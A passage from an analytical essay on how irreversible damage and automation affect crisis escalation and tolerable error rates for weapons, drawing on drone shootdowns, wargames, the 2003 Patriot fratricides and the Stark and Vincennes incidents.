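In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored the loss. A month later Turkey shot down a Russian jet, killing one of the two men aboard, and Russia responded by bombing Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) uses these cases to ask why governments react so differently to losing a drone than to losing a crewed aircraft.

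Russia also imposed sanctions on Turkey, but began lifting them in June 2016, after Turkey's president sent a letter of regret. Relations between the two governments moved back towards their earlier state, somewhat as prices rebound after a crash, although nobody could restore the jet or the pilot. The recovery did not help the pilot's family, just as a price rebound does not help someone who sold at the bottom.

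### Why a pause does less in a crisis

After the five-second halt in E-mini trading on 6 May 2010, traders who looked for bad news about the underlying companies found none, and those who bought early stood to profit. If a missile has wrecked a ship, a government that pauses to check will find that the damage is real. It also gains little by being the first to act as if calm had returned, and it may lose more if the other side attacks again.

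The damage also changes what each side can do next. Suppose two rivals have ten missile ships each, and a faulty system sinks three ships on one side. During a pause, that side has seven ships against ten and has to worry that a second attack would leave it unable to fire back. It may scatter its ships, call up reserves or prepare to fire first. The other side sees these preparations and can't be sure they are defensive.

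Lin-Greenberg distinguishes two motives for retaliation. The first is leaders' desire to prevent the next attack and their fear that doing nothing will make them look weak. The second is anger, which makes people more willing to take risks to punish an opponent. Anger can cool during a pause, but the public can also learn who died in that time.

An attacker can say that it made a mistake, but a state that attacked on purpose would have good reason to say the same, and Iran's first account of flight 752 was false. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises* (Leys 2018) discusses a proposal to give autonomous weapons a "black box" that records why they acted as they did. Leys thinks this record would be of limited use if the malfunction had already started a conflict. The victim would also have to trust that nobody had altered the record, and the owner might not want to reveal how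 its weapon chooses targets.

### Iran and the Global Hawk, June 2019

Even so, states often accept losses they cannot reverse. On 20 June 2019, Iran's Revolutionary Guards shot down an RQ-4 Global Hawk, a large American surveillance drone, near the Strait of Hormuz. Nobody died, but Lin-Greenberg puts the drone's price at $130 million, slightly more than one estimate of the combined price of the three F-15Es lost over Kuwait in 2026.

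CENTCOM's *U.S. Air Forces Central Command Statement on the Shoot Down* (2019) placed the drone in international airspace. According to the United States Institute of Peace, Iran said the drone had entered Iranian airspace and ignored radio warnings, but Iran also said it did not want a conflict.

Amir Ali Hajizadeh, who commanded the Guards' aerospace force, also said that his forces could have shot down an American P-8 patrol aircraft with 35 people aboard. According to *Iran Chose To Take Out Drone Instead of Manned Navy Jet* (2019), he said they had picked the drone to avoid the possibility of all-out war. *Iran said it could have shot down a US plane* (Browne and Bozorgmehr, 2019) reported that an American official confirmed a P-8 had been in the area but said it was in international airspace, and that the Navy gave its usual crew as nine. The Americans could therefore confirm that the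 aircraft had been nearby, but not why Iran had not attacked it.

President Trump suggested that a rogue Iranian officer might have done something "loose and stupid". The Washington Times (2019) noted that this explanation would have given both sides an easy way out, but that Hajizadeh contradicted it by saying Iran had meant to send a message. The crisis calmed down anyway, so restraint did not depend on a credible claim of accident.

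About a day after the shootdown, American forces prepared to strike three targets. Trump wrote that he stopped the attack ten minutes beforehand, when a general told him to expect 150 deaths, which he called "not proportionate to shooting down an unmanned drone". The details are doubtful. According to DW's *Trump called off Iran strikes over potential death toll* (2019), Trump told NBC that he had not given final approval and that no planes were in the air, but earlier reports had said planes and ships were already moving. Mother Jones (2019) found it unlikely that a president would hear a casualty estimate only ten minutes before an attack. In all the accounts, however, the United States planned a strike and did not carry it out. It responded with a cyberattack instead.

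Trump also said that a person aboard the drone would have made "a big, big difference", and his later decisions fit that remark. In December 2019 a rocket attack in Iraq killed an American contractor. The United States blamed an Iranian-backed militia, bombed it two days later, and within a week had killed Qassem Soleimani, one of Iran's most senior generals. The contractor's death was not the only difference between the two cases, because tensions had grown since June. Leaders also don't always describe their own motives accurately, and Fortune (2019) noted that Trump had long opposed being drawn into a war in the Middle East.

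Iran retaliated by firing missiles at American troops but killed none of them, and Trump did not strike back. The exchange between the two governments stopped there, but an Iranian crew had already shot down flight 752.

### India's missile, March 2022

On the evening of 9 March 2022 an Indian missile, apparently a supersonic BrahMos cruise missile, flew into Pakistan and crashed near the town of Mian Channu, about 124 kilometres inside the border. Both countries have nuclear weapons. Pakistan said the missile carried no warhead. It damaged some property but killed nobody.

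The missile was in the air for about seven minutes, less than four of them over Pakistan. No leader could have held a useful meeting in that time. Pakistan's leaders had time only afterwards, because no second missile came.

India used that time poorly. Pakistan's military announced the crash the next day, but India said nothing publicly until 11 March, when it blamed a technical malfunction during routine maintenance and called the launch deeply regrettable. Pakistan complained that India had failed to warn it. It also asked for a joint investigation, which India did not grant. In August India dismissed three air force officers for departing from standard procedures, which shifted the official explanation from a technical fault to human error.

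Within days of the missile's crash, Bloomberg reported that Pakistan had prepared to fire a similar missile back but held off because its first assessment suggested that something had gone wrong. A single missile without a warhead, fired on an otherwise quiet day, made little sense as an attack. If India had fired the same missile by accident during a border battle, Pakistan would have had much less reason to suspect a mistake.

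The incident is good evidence that a rival can recognise an accident, but weaker evidence that a crisis can calm down after irreversible damage, since Pakistan lost almost nothing it could not repair. Pakistan said the missile had endangered passenger aircraft. If it had hit one, Pakistan's government would have had to decide, during India's two days of silence, how to respond to a few hundred deaths.

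India and Pakistan faced a harder test in April 2025, when gunmen killed 26 people, most of them tourists, in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. Fifteen days after the attack, India bombed sites in Pakistan and Pakistani-administered Kashmir. For four days the two sides attacked each other with missiles, aircraft and large numbers of drones. Dozens of people died, and India later acknowledged losing fighter aircraft. On 10 May senior officers from the two armies agreed by telephone to stop fighting.

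Even nuclear-armed rivals can therefore stop fighting after losses that neither can reverse. But in this case both retaliated before they stopped, and they had days in which outside governments could press them and officers could make a telephone call.

### Losing a drone and losing a crew

Historical cases differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of a death, so Lin-Greenberg tried to isolate it with wargames. He randomly assigned 28 people with military experience to seven teams. Each team had 30 minutes to plan an American response after a fictional country, Katunia, shot down a reconnaissance aircraft over the territory of an American ally. Four teams read that the aircraft was an unarmed Predator drone. The other three read that it was a crewed plane and that all four people aboard had died. The scenarios were otherwise identical.

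| What the team planned or discussed | Lost a drone (4 teams) | Lost a crew (3 teams) |
|---|---|---|
| Military strikes | 0 | 3 |
| Sending forces to the wreck | 1, only "if easy" | 2 |
| Weakening Katunia's forces | 0 | 3 |
| Fear of unwanted escalation | 4 | 2 |
| Fear of looking weak | 3 | 2 |
| Punishing Katunia | 0 | 2 |

Members of the drone teams joked about the loss, and one suggested sending Katunia a bill. They still wanted to discourage further attacks, so they proposed diplomatic protests, fighter escorts or a show of force. One team agreed that it was "not going to war over a Predator". Members of the crewed teams spoke more angrily, but they also tried to limit their response. One planned to hit a single missile launcher from friendly airspace, and another chose military hangars because few people were likely to be inside.

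With only seven teams, the result could be due to chance, though that is unlikely. If three of the teams would have chosen to strike whichever aircraft they had lost, chance alone would have put exactly those three in the crewed condition one time in 35.

Lin-Greenberg surveyed 158 American officers, who chose one of five responses ranging from no action to a limited airstrike. On average, they chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to an attack on a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot had been rescued. This suggests that they considered the risk to people as well as deaths.

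Both experiments had only American participants, almost all of them from the military, and civilian leaders may decide differently. Lin-Greenberg describes a large American mobilisation after North Korea shot down a reconnaissance plane in 1969, killing 31 people, but President Nixon did not order a strike. The United States also did not attack Iraq after 37 sailors died on the frigate Stark. In both cases, presidents held back after far more deaths than the four that led all three teams to plan a strike. Unlike a president, the players did not have to live with the consequences of a war, and their session ended after half an hour.

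The experiments also stopped after one move and nobody played Katunia, so they show how Americans might respond to a loss but not whether the other side would then have backed down. Katunia also fired deliberately, and a team that had received a prompt apology for a software error might have chosen differently, even with four people dead.

An incident in September 2025 fits the results for drones. About 20 Russian drones entered Poland overnight, and Polish and allied forces shot down several. Russia said it had not planned to hit targets in Poland, and Belarus suggested that jamming had sent drones off course. Trump said the incursion could have been a mistake, but Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, publicly rejected that explanation. Poland asked to consult its NATO allies, and the alliance strengthened its air defences, but no member attacked Russia. The allies did not need to agree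 on whether it was an accident, probably because nobody had died.

However, mild responses may encourage more attacks. Lin-Greenberg found in another wargame that leaders who expect no retaliation may be more willing to shoot down a rival's drones. Boston University reports that he also argues in *The Remote Revolution* that governments use force more readily when none of their own people are at risk, which leads to more frequent but generally less intense conflicts. If each drone loss carries a 1 percent chance of leading to war, ten losses carry a combined chance of nearly 10 percent. A country may also respond more harshly as repeated losses shrink its drone fleet.

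### When robots fought first

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), from the American research organisation RAND, describes a wargame that shows how a series of losses of uncrewed systems can lead to deaths. Yuna Huh Wong and her colleagues set it in a future East Asia where China was the dominant power and the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to counterbalance it. All four had AI and autonomous systems. Wong said in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that the researchers had wondered beforehand whether robots might destroy only one another while nobody cared.

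An article from Japan's Sasakawa Peace Foundation describes the moves. China's AI sent one destroyer to blockade a single Japanese port, which puzzled the American side. When the blockade failed, China began unrestricted submarine operations and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. Japan and the United States sent forces to hunt the submarines, and China shot down their uncrewed aircraft.

Nobody had died up to this point. The two allies then decided that China had gone too far and sank a crewed Chinese submarine. Wong recalled that the first deaths "really raised the temperature". China fired missiles at the allied fleets around the Senkaku Islands, which both China and Japan claim, causing damage and casualties. The fleets withdrew and China declared victory, but the American side said it would have considered attacking China's aircraft carriers if play had continued.

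RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation, but in the Sasakawa account, people deliberately moved from destroying machines to killing a crew. The machines contributed by making moves that the other side couldn't interpret and by destroying targets that seemed low-stakes. Each uncrewed loss was tolerable, but together the losses led the allies to hit something that mattered more.

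RAND expected the least escalation when people make the decisions and machines face the danger, and the most when machines decide and people are exposed. China's side in the game came closer to the second arrangement. Killing a crew is so dangerous because it will probably bring a response, but RAND also found that crewed forces may be better at deterring an attack, partly because an opponent knows this.

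This evidence is more limited than Lin-Greenberg's. It comes from a single game that wasn't repeated with an uncrewed submarine or slower machines, so it can't show whether the submarine's crew or the machines' speed made the difference. The game does show one plausible route from robot losses to human deaths, though other players might have taken a different one.

### Ending escalation without undoing damage

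A crisis can end while r, the recoverable fraction, is still 0. If a mistaken attack sinks a ship and kills all 200 people aboard, a perfect ceasefire cannot bring them back, but it prevents another sinking. Conversely, a state may repair all the damage it caused to another's computers and still face retaliation from a government that no longer trusts it. Calculating a tolerable error rate therefore requires both r and a separate estimate of the further losses that an error provokes.

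Preventing those further losses took time in each real case. In November 2022, during a large Russian attack on Ukraine, a missile killed two people in the Polish village of Przewodów, near the Ukrainian border. Early reports blamed Russia. By the next day, Poland and NATO had concluded that the missile was probably a stray from Ukraine's air defences. A system that automatically struck back at the most likely attacker might have hit Russia over an accident with a Ukrainian missile.

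Trump had about a day to decide how to respond in 2019, and Pakistan had as long as it wanted after the Indian missile landed. Lin-Greenberg's teams had only 30 minutes, but that was enough time for people to object to one another's plans and ask what a Predator was worth. Two automated systems that each take ten seconds to return fire could exchange 180 shots in 30 minutes and 8,640 in a day. They would probably run out of missiles before reaching those totals, perhaps even before anyone had counted the people killed by the first shot.

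Apart from the problem of speed, RAND expects machines to be worse than people at reading signals, especially signals of de-escalation. Iran's message in 2019 depended on the Americans understanding why it had spared a crewed aircraft. A retaliation program would have to treat such a withheld attack as a reason not to fire. CNAS, an American think tank, warned in 2021 that combat too fast for people could also make a war harder to end.

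History gives some reason for hope. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) write in *A Stable Nuclear Future* that they know of no accidental war, although accidents have often raised tensions. They add that well-designed automation could give leaders more time, for example by identifying a threat sooner. A system that told Pakistan within seconds that a single missile was heading for farmland would have made restraint easier.

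But the restraint in those past crises depended on people deciding whether to respond. Automation may preserve that restraint if it only gives people information faster, but a system that launches the response itself removes their decision.

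## How irreversibility changes the tolerable error rate

Two weapons with the same sensor and targeting program can differ greatly in damage potential, the harm a failing system can do before a person corrects it. Scharre compares weapons that attack radars. HARM, an American missile, flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar its operator already knows or suspects is there. The Harpy, a drone that destroys itself along with its target, can circle for more than two and a half hours and attack any radar it finds. If the program mistook civilian radars for enemy ones, a Harpy would have over 30 times as long as a HARM to find one.

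Each of these weapons can hit only one wrong target. A reusable drone with several missiles could keep hitting wrong targets until it ran out of missiles, unless a person had to approve each shot. Scharre also counts all the weapons of one type operating at once, because they share the same software and its flaws. One faulty drone with six missiles can hit six wrong targets, and fifty such drones can hit 300.

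### Adding recovery to damage potential

A simple formula can combine damage potential with repair. The formula is only an illustration, and nobody has fitted it to a real weapon:

Expected lasting loss = n × p × v × T × L × (1 − r)

Here n is exposure, the number of encounters in which the system could make an error, and p is the chance that it fails in any one of them. A failing system takes v wrong actions per second for T seconds, until someone stops it, and each wrong action causes a loss L. People later restore a fraction r of the loss, so the fraction 1 − r is permanent.

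Suppose a system has 100,000 encounters a year and fails in one of every 10,000, or ten times a year. Each failure lasts a minute, during which the system takes a wrong action every five seconds, or 12 in total. If each action costs $1 million, a year's failures cost $120 million. The lasting loss is $1.2 million if people can restore 99 percent of that, and the full $120 million if they can restore nothing. To bring the irreversible loss down to $1.2 million by making failures rarer, the failure rate has to fall a hundredfold, to one in a million encounters.

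| Recoverable fraction (r) | Failure rate that gives a lasting loss of $1.2 million a year |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.9 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.5 | 1 in 500,000 |
| 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

The tolerable error rate falls tenfold as r, the share of damage that can be undone, drops from 0.99 to 0.9, but only twofold as r drops from 0.5 to 0. A navy that learned to repair half the damage from its mistakes could therefore accept only twice as many of them. To accept as many as a system whose mistakes are almost fully reversible, it would have to repair nearly all the damage. Even in markets, damage isn't always repaired that fully, since someone who sold near the bottom of a crash may recover nothing.

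Ammunition limits v × T. If the system in the example carried only four missiles, it would run out after about 20 seconds, and the rest of the minute's delay would add no damage. A quicker operator shortens T, which may prevent a second wrong missile but cannot undo the first if it has already hit an airliner.

In its 2012 trading error, Knight Capital lost only about $115 on each trade, but it made roughly 1,500 trades a second and took 45 minutes to stop. Min and Borch quote the SEC's conclusion that, without proper controls, speed can "turn an otherwise manageable error into an extreme event". By contrast, the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 involved very few wrong decisions, but each one killed people.

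### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot missile system's role in the invasion of Iraq was to stop ballistic missiles. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, it had no assigned role against aircraft but could defend itself against missiles that home in on radars.

At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's radar misidentified it as an anti-radiation missile heading straight for the battery. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), programmers had based the software's criteria for identifying such missiles on the many types available worldwide, rather than on those Iraq was known to have. The criteria were so broad that an aircraft coming in to land could meet them.

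The British inquiry concluded that the Tornado did not answer the battery's encrypted query because its identification equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure that was not indicated in the cockpit. Coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but the battery had not loaded it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew could reach their headquarters only through a neighbouring battery and had poor information about the surrounding airspace.

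The crew had about a minute to decide. They followed the rules for self-defence and fired, killing the pilot and navigator. The inquiry found that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

Two days later a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and destroyed it with a missile, though nobody was hurt.

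After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second look before any launch. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) reports that batteries kept their automatic mode on but put their launchers on standby, so the system could not fire until someone returned a launcher to "ready". Hawley is a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who has worked with the Patriot for more than 35 years.

That safeguard failed on 2 April. When the false missile track appeared, an officer at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. He only wanted them to prepare, but the first available launcher fired. The Register (2004) reported that two Patriots hit the F/A-18 of Lieutenant Nathan White, who was flying back to the carrier Kitty Hawk.

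An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer because he had not called off the missiles in flight. Hawley thought this unfair because the board knew the outcome, which the officer had not known at the time.

Lewis (2018) writes instead, in *AI and Autonomy in War*, that the operator approved the shot despite information that the target was not a missile. Hawley's version is probably more reliable because he led the Army's study of the human errors behind the shootdowns and explains how an order to prepare became an order to fire. But the Defense Science Board cautions that investigators often lacked the data to establish exact causes.

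The Army could have known about much of this beforehand. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, writes that a series of tests had shown the Patriot misclassifying targets, but the warning did not reach the crews' training. The Defense Science Board notes that the encrypted identification system had also performed poorly in many exercises. In a briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army admitted that officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years and had become less skilled at keeping track of aircraft.

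### Two errors in eleven, or two in millions

American Patriot units fired on nine ballistic missiles and two friendly aircraft during the campaign, according to Hawley. Two of the 11 engagements were therefore wrong, or 18 percent, a rate the Army considered unacceptable. Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, counts three incidents among 12 engagements and gets 25 percent, but in the third incident an F-16 fired on the Patriot.

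The Patriot's errors were rare relative to how often it could have made one. The Defense Science Board reports that coalition aircraft made 41,000 flights and that there were about 60 Patriot batteries. Two shootdowns in 41,000 flights is one in 20,500. If every flight had passed every battery once, there would have been about 2.5 million chances for an error, and the error rate would have been roughly one in 1.2 million. This figure is rough because many flights never came near most of the batteries, and some aircraft passed the same battery repeatedly. The Board says the possible observations of friendly aircraft were "in the millions".

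Both calculations are correct. The 18 percent is the share of the Patriot's targets that were friendly, while the one in a million is the chance that it would fire at a friendly aircraft it observed. The figures differ so much because friendly flights outnumbered Iraqi missiles by more than 4,000 to one.

If Iraq had fired 900 missiles instead of nine, and the Patriots had engaged them all while making the same two mistakes, only 0.2 percent of engagements would have been wrong, even though the Patriot would have been no better at recognising friendly aircraft. If Iraq had fired none and the Patriots had still made those two mistakes, all the engagements would have been wrong.

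The physicist Theodore Postol went further in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*, arguing that there was no reason to fire at any aircraft because Iraq's air force was not flying. By that standard, both Patriot firings at aircraft were wrong. But a ban on shooting at aircraft might not have saved either crew, because the system had classified both targets as missiles.

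The formula works only if p and n come from the same count. Multiplying 18 percent by 11 engagements gives two errors, and so does multiplying one in 1.25 million by 2.5 million observations. Mixing the counts would predict either almost no accidents (one in 1.25 million times 11) or 450,000 (18 percent times 2.5 million).

The error rate per flight or per observation is more useful for planning, because a commander can estimate how many friendly aircraft will be in the air. A crew looking at an alarm has more use for the share of past alarms that were false. If they knew that nearly one target in five would turn out to be friendly, they would have good reason to check again.

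Two events are also too few to estimate a rate precisely. If such errors are independent, two in one campaign give a 95 percent confidence interval for the long-run average of 0.24 to 7.2 per campaign, or one in 170,000 flights to one in 5,700.

### Testing for rare failures

A system with a one-in-a-million failure rate will probably fail at least once in a million independent encounters. The chance of no failures is 0.999999 to the millionth power, or about 37 percent, which leaves a 63 percent chance of at least one. The chance of two or more is 26 percent.

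To show with 95 percent confidence that a system fails less than once in a million encounters, testers need about three million trials without a failure. A system that failed at a rate of one in a million would have only a 5 percent chance of passing them all. If one failure occurs, the number of trials needed rises to about 4.7 million. If engineers then change the software to remove the fault, testers should, strictly speaking, start again, because the earlier trials were of a different program.

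Irreversible damage also makes testing harder. In the earlier example, a fall in r from 0.99 to 0 lowered the tolerable failure rate from one in 10,000 to one in a million. Testers need about 30,000 failure-free trials to show that a system meets the first rate, and three million to show that it meets the second. At one trial a minute, day and night, the first test takes three weeks and the second takes almost six years.

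Simulation can make trials much faster, but it only helps if the simulated encounters resemble real ones. Ding describes a 1988 report by Congress's auditors, which found that crews testing Aegis, the air defence system on American cruisers, could guess roughly when a test attack would come, from which direction and what kind it would be. Three million trials like that would provide little evidence of how Aegis and its crews would perform in a surprise attack.

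Some failures also depend on conditions that nobody thinks to test. Scharre recounts that all the onboard computers on eight F-22 fighters failed as the jets crossed the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific. The engineers knew about the date line, but their tests had not shown how the software would react to it.

Careful programming reduces such faults but does not eliminate them. Scharre cites estimates that the software industry averages 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines of code, and that rigorous testing has sometimes cut this to between 0.1 and 0.5. The F-35 fighter has more than 20 million lines, so even the lower rates would leave 2,000 to 10,000 errors. Most may never matter, but it is hard to know which ones will.

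Lewis points out that systems that learn add another difficulty. If a system keeps changing in use, the version that makes a decision in combat may differ from the version that passed the tests.

When errors are reversible, people can learn a system's failure rate by using it. An exchange can cancel a faulty program's absurd trades and then tighten its rules, as American exchanges did after the 2010 flash crash. The Army also learned a great deal about the Patriot's reliability from the 41,000 flights over Iraq, but the system's errors killed three people.

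### When one error provokes another

So far the formula counts only the failing system's own actions, but an opponent may respond to them. Let m be the average number of further harmful actions, by either side, that each wrong action provokes. If m is 0.5, 100 wrong actions provoke 50 more, which provoke 25, and so on, for a total approaching 200. In general, the original number is multiplied by 1 + m + m² + m³ + …, which equals 1/(1 − m) as long as m is below 1.

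The table extends the earlier example to damage that nobody can repair, on the assumption that each provoked action does as much harm as the original error.

| Further actions per wrong action (m) | Total harm is multiplied by | Tolerable failure rate | Failure-free trials needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 in 1 million | 3 million |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 in 2 million | 6 million |
| 0.9 | 10 | 1 in 10 million | 30 million |
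| 0.99 | 100 | 1 in 100 million | 300 million |

At m = 0.9, with damage that people can't restore at all (r = 0), the system may fail only a thousandth as often as one that provokes no response and whose damage people can restore 99 percent of. Testing whether it meets that limit would take 57 years at one trial a minute.

At m = 1, each round of responses is on average as large as the one before. A particular exchange may still die out by chance, but the average total has no limit, so the formula gives no answer. The rounds grow when m is above 1. At m = 1.2, 100 wrong actions lead to about 620 in the tenth round of responses alone. A real exchange would stop when the weapons or targets ran out, or when people halted it. In that case, making the first error rarer would make a disaster less likely but would not reduce its size.

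The sales of 6 May 2010 may well have pushed m above 1 for a few minutes in the futures market, but prices then recovered much of what they had lost in the further sales. In war, the damage from the responses may be as permanent as the damage from the first error.

A military can estimate p by testing its own system, but m depends on how another country's machines and officers will react. When m is close to 1, small differences in it greatly change the total harm. If planners believe m is 0.9 and it is really 0.95, the total harm is twice what they expect.

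There is little evidence about m in real conflicts. The F-16 pilot in 2003 responded to a single radar lock by destroying the battery, and the exchange ended there. Pakistan did not fire back after India's stray missile in 2022. People made both decisions, so these cases are weak evidence of how automated systems would respond to each other.

Measures that make one system safer can raise the risk for others. Min and Borch argue that under some market conditions, firms' own efforts to be reliable can make the whole market less stable. For instance, if every firm switches off its program when prices look wrong, nobody is left to buy. Similarly, an air defence that fires sooner may be better protected against a surprise attack but give its opponent less time to correct a mistake.

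### What an average leaves out

The formula gives an average, and very different risks can have the same average. For example, two fleets of 100 armed drones could each average one failure per war. In the first, each drone independently has a 1 percent chance of failing, and more than five failures would be very unusual. In the second, all the drones share a flaw, and there is a 1 percent chance that something will trigger it in all of them, so either none fail or all 100 do.

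A country that could absorb one bad engagement every few years might not survive a hundred in one afternoon. The difference might not matter much if people could undo the damage quickly, but when they can't, a government may reasonably prefer a system with a higher average loss if its failures stay small.

Scharre uses the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident as an example of failures with a shared cause. The plant had 13 backup generators. If each had an independent 1 percent chance of failing, 12 failing at once would be practically impossible. But the generators that failed stood on low ground, and a single tsunami flooded them.

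Shared causes also make the testing calculation unreliable. Suppose a system fails once per million encounters on average, but a rare condition triggers its failures in groups of ten. It would pass a test of three million encounters without any failure about 74 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent if the failures were independent.

The hardest number to estimate may be p. Scharre draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", under which serious accidents are rare but eventually inevitable in systems where parts interact in ways nobody expects and one failure leads to the next too quickly for people to step in. Designers of such a system often can't predict its accident rate, because they don't know all the ways it can fail. If so, a claim that a new autonomous weapon fails only once in a million encounters deserves little trust unless the designers can say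 what could make it fail and how they tested for that.

### Comparing machines with people

People also make fatal mistakes with weapons, so a machine should not have to be perfect if the alternative is a tired crew. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air flight 655 and killed all 290 people aboard. Ding writes that the ship's Aegis system correctly showed the airliner climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending, as an attacking aircraft might.

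Ding traces part of this error to the design of the display, which did not show how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending. Operators had to work this out during a battle by comparing readings taken at different times. In the 1970s, an engineer with combat experience had argued unsuccessfully for an indicator that would show it. So even when the machine's data are correct and people make the mistake, the machine's design may have made that mistake more likely.

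In his report for CNA, an American research organisation that works for the Navy, Lewis says he thinks common fears about autonomous weapons are overstated. Some are about a machine with general intelligence and a will of its own, which he considered a distant prospect in 2018. That part of his case looks weaker in 2026. Other fears, he argues, are based on the idea that a weapon acts alone, when in practice commanders plan the operation, gather intelligence and set rules for the use of force.

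He gives the example of Afghanistan, where commanders reduced civilian casualties by changing how they planned operations. For instance, they placed snipers in advance so that troops would need fewer bombs and artillery shells, and they spent more time learning what normal activity in an area looked like. Soldiers then had fewer decisions to make under pressure. In the formula, such changes can lower both exposure and the chance of an error in each encounter, whether a person or a machine fires the weapon.

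Lewis discusses an ethical standard under which a machine should pose less risk to civilians than a human soldier would. He thinks machines can meet it in some settings but not in others. For example, it is relatively easy to tell a very fast missile from an airliner by its movement, but hard to tell an insurgent from a villager who carries a gun for self-defence.

The loss of the Tornado weakens Lewis's argument on both counts. The Patriot's software mistook the aircraft for a missile partly because of how it moved, and the planning around the weapon also failed. The officers who drew up the aircraft's route had not accounted for the Patriot batteries, and the battery that fired lacked the codes and communications that might have corrected the error. Lewis does not claim that autonomous weapons are safe, and he warns that they may have fewer chances to communicate and no operator to step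 in when the information is misleading.

Scharre accepts that a machine may make fewer mistakes than a person, but he is concerned that it may repeat them. Thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make the same mistake in the same way because people differ, whereas thousands of copies of a program may do so.

A machine that makes fewer mistakes than a human crew can still do more harm if it fires many missiles before someone stops it. Suppose a crew makes a wrong decision once in 10,000 encounters and fires one missile each time before realising what has happened. In a million encounters, the crew fires 100 missiles wrongly. A machine that fails once in 100,000 encounters, but fires 12 missiles each time, fires 120. If it fired one missile per failure, it would fire 10, a tenth of the crew's total.

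This comparison doesn't depend on r, because a missile fired in error does the same lasting damage whether a person or a machine fires it. Both people and machines need a lower error rate when the damage is irreversible, but irreversibility also makes failures that can spread through a whole fleet more dangerous. Making people or machines slower to fire only partly solves the problem, since an attack that gets through can also do permanent damage.

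A human check on a machine helps only if the person makes different errors from the machine. If a machine wrongly proposes a target once in 10,000 encounters and an operator catches nine of every ten errors, the rate falls to one in 100,000 encounters. If the operator approves everything, it stays at one in 10,000. Patriot crews in 2003 were close to approving everything. Hawley quotes a description of their culture as "Reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question."

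This also weakens Scharre's argument that human variety protects against mass errors. Training can teach thousands of people to accept the same machine's classification, and they will then repeat its mistakes. The Defense Science Board recommended giving Patriot operators more control over the system's decisions, with matching changes to the software, displays and training.

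## When holding fire is also irreversible

A navy could eliminate wrongful fire by never firing, but some of its sailors would then die in attacks they could have stopped. Those deaths are irreversible too, which is the strongest objection to demanding a near-zero error rate from a defence. The crews of two American warships made opposite mistakes in the Persian Gulf. The crew of the frigate Stark held fire in May 1987 and lost 37 sailors, while the crew of the cruiser Vincennes fired in July 1988 and killed all 290 people aboard an airliner.

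### Eleven minutes aboard the Stark

The Stark was patrolling international waters during the Iran-Iraq War. According to the investigation report the US Navy (2018) released, the ship detected an Iraqi Mirage fighter at 8:58 p.m. The crew already knew the fighter was Iraqi because an American radar plane had been tracking it.

At 9:03, when the jet was 43 nautical miles away, a radar operator asked permission to send it the standard radio warning. The officer in charge of the ship's defences replied, "No, wait". Two minutes later the jet turned towards the Stark, but nobody in the control room noticed. The officer saw the change of course at about 9:07, around the time the pilot launched the first of two Exocet anti-ship missiles. The crew sent two radio warnings at 9:08, and both missiles hit at 9:09. The Stark never fired a weapon. *Remembering the attack on the USS Stark* (Crane, 2019)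 reports 37 dead and 21 wounded.

The crew had some reason to expect the jet to fly past. According to the US Naval Institute's *Stark Report*, Iraqi aircraft had flown 330 missions of this kind in nine months and hit 40 ships, but had never attacked an American warship. Commanders also worried about shooting down a friendly Iraqi jet. But intelligence officers had warned the Stark about indiscriminate attacks, and its rules read, "We do not want, nor intend, to absorb a first attack."

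The ship's crew could have done much to defend it without shooting at the jet. Its Phalanx, an automatic gun for destroying incoming missiles, stayed on standby, and the gun's operator had gone to the toilet. Another operator had switched off the audible missile alarm because, he said, it went off too easily. Three days earlier, the destroyer Coontz had asked an approaching Mirage to identify itself. While waiting for an answer, the Coontz's crew turned the ship so that they could aim its weapons at the jet, put a missile on the launcher and armed the decoys, though the jet never turned towards the Coontz.

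Rear Admiral Grant Sharp, who led the Navy's investigation, concluded that the Stark could have defended itself without taking the first hit if the crew had used its combat system properly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack*. The US Naval Institute was less certain about the Phalanx, because the missiles may have approached along the edge of the weapon's blind zone.

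The Stark's sailors were also victims of wrongful fire. The Los Angeles Times (1987) reported that the Iraqi pilot believed his target was inside a zone that Iran had closed to foreign ships, though American tracking data put the frigate 10 to 15 miles outside it.

### Seven minutes aboard the Vincennes

After the attack on the Stark, American commanders in the Gulf received revised rules stressing that they did not have to wait to be shot at. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) describes this change and lists the attack among the reasons for the decision to fire on flight 655.

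The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian military aircraft also used. The ship detected it 47 miles away, and the captain, Will Rogers, decided to fire 7 minutes and 5 seconds later. He had known of a possible threat for only about 3 minutes and 40 seconds, and had less than a minute for the final decision. One of the ship's guns had jammed, and the ship was turning so hard that books and loose equipment fell from the desks in the control room.

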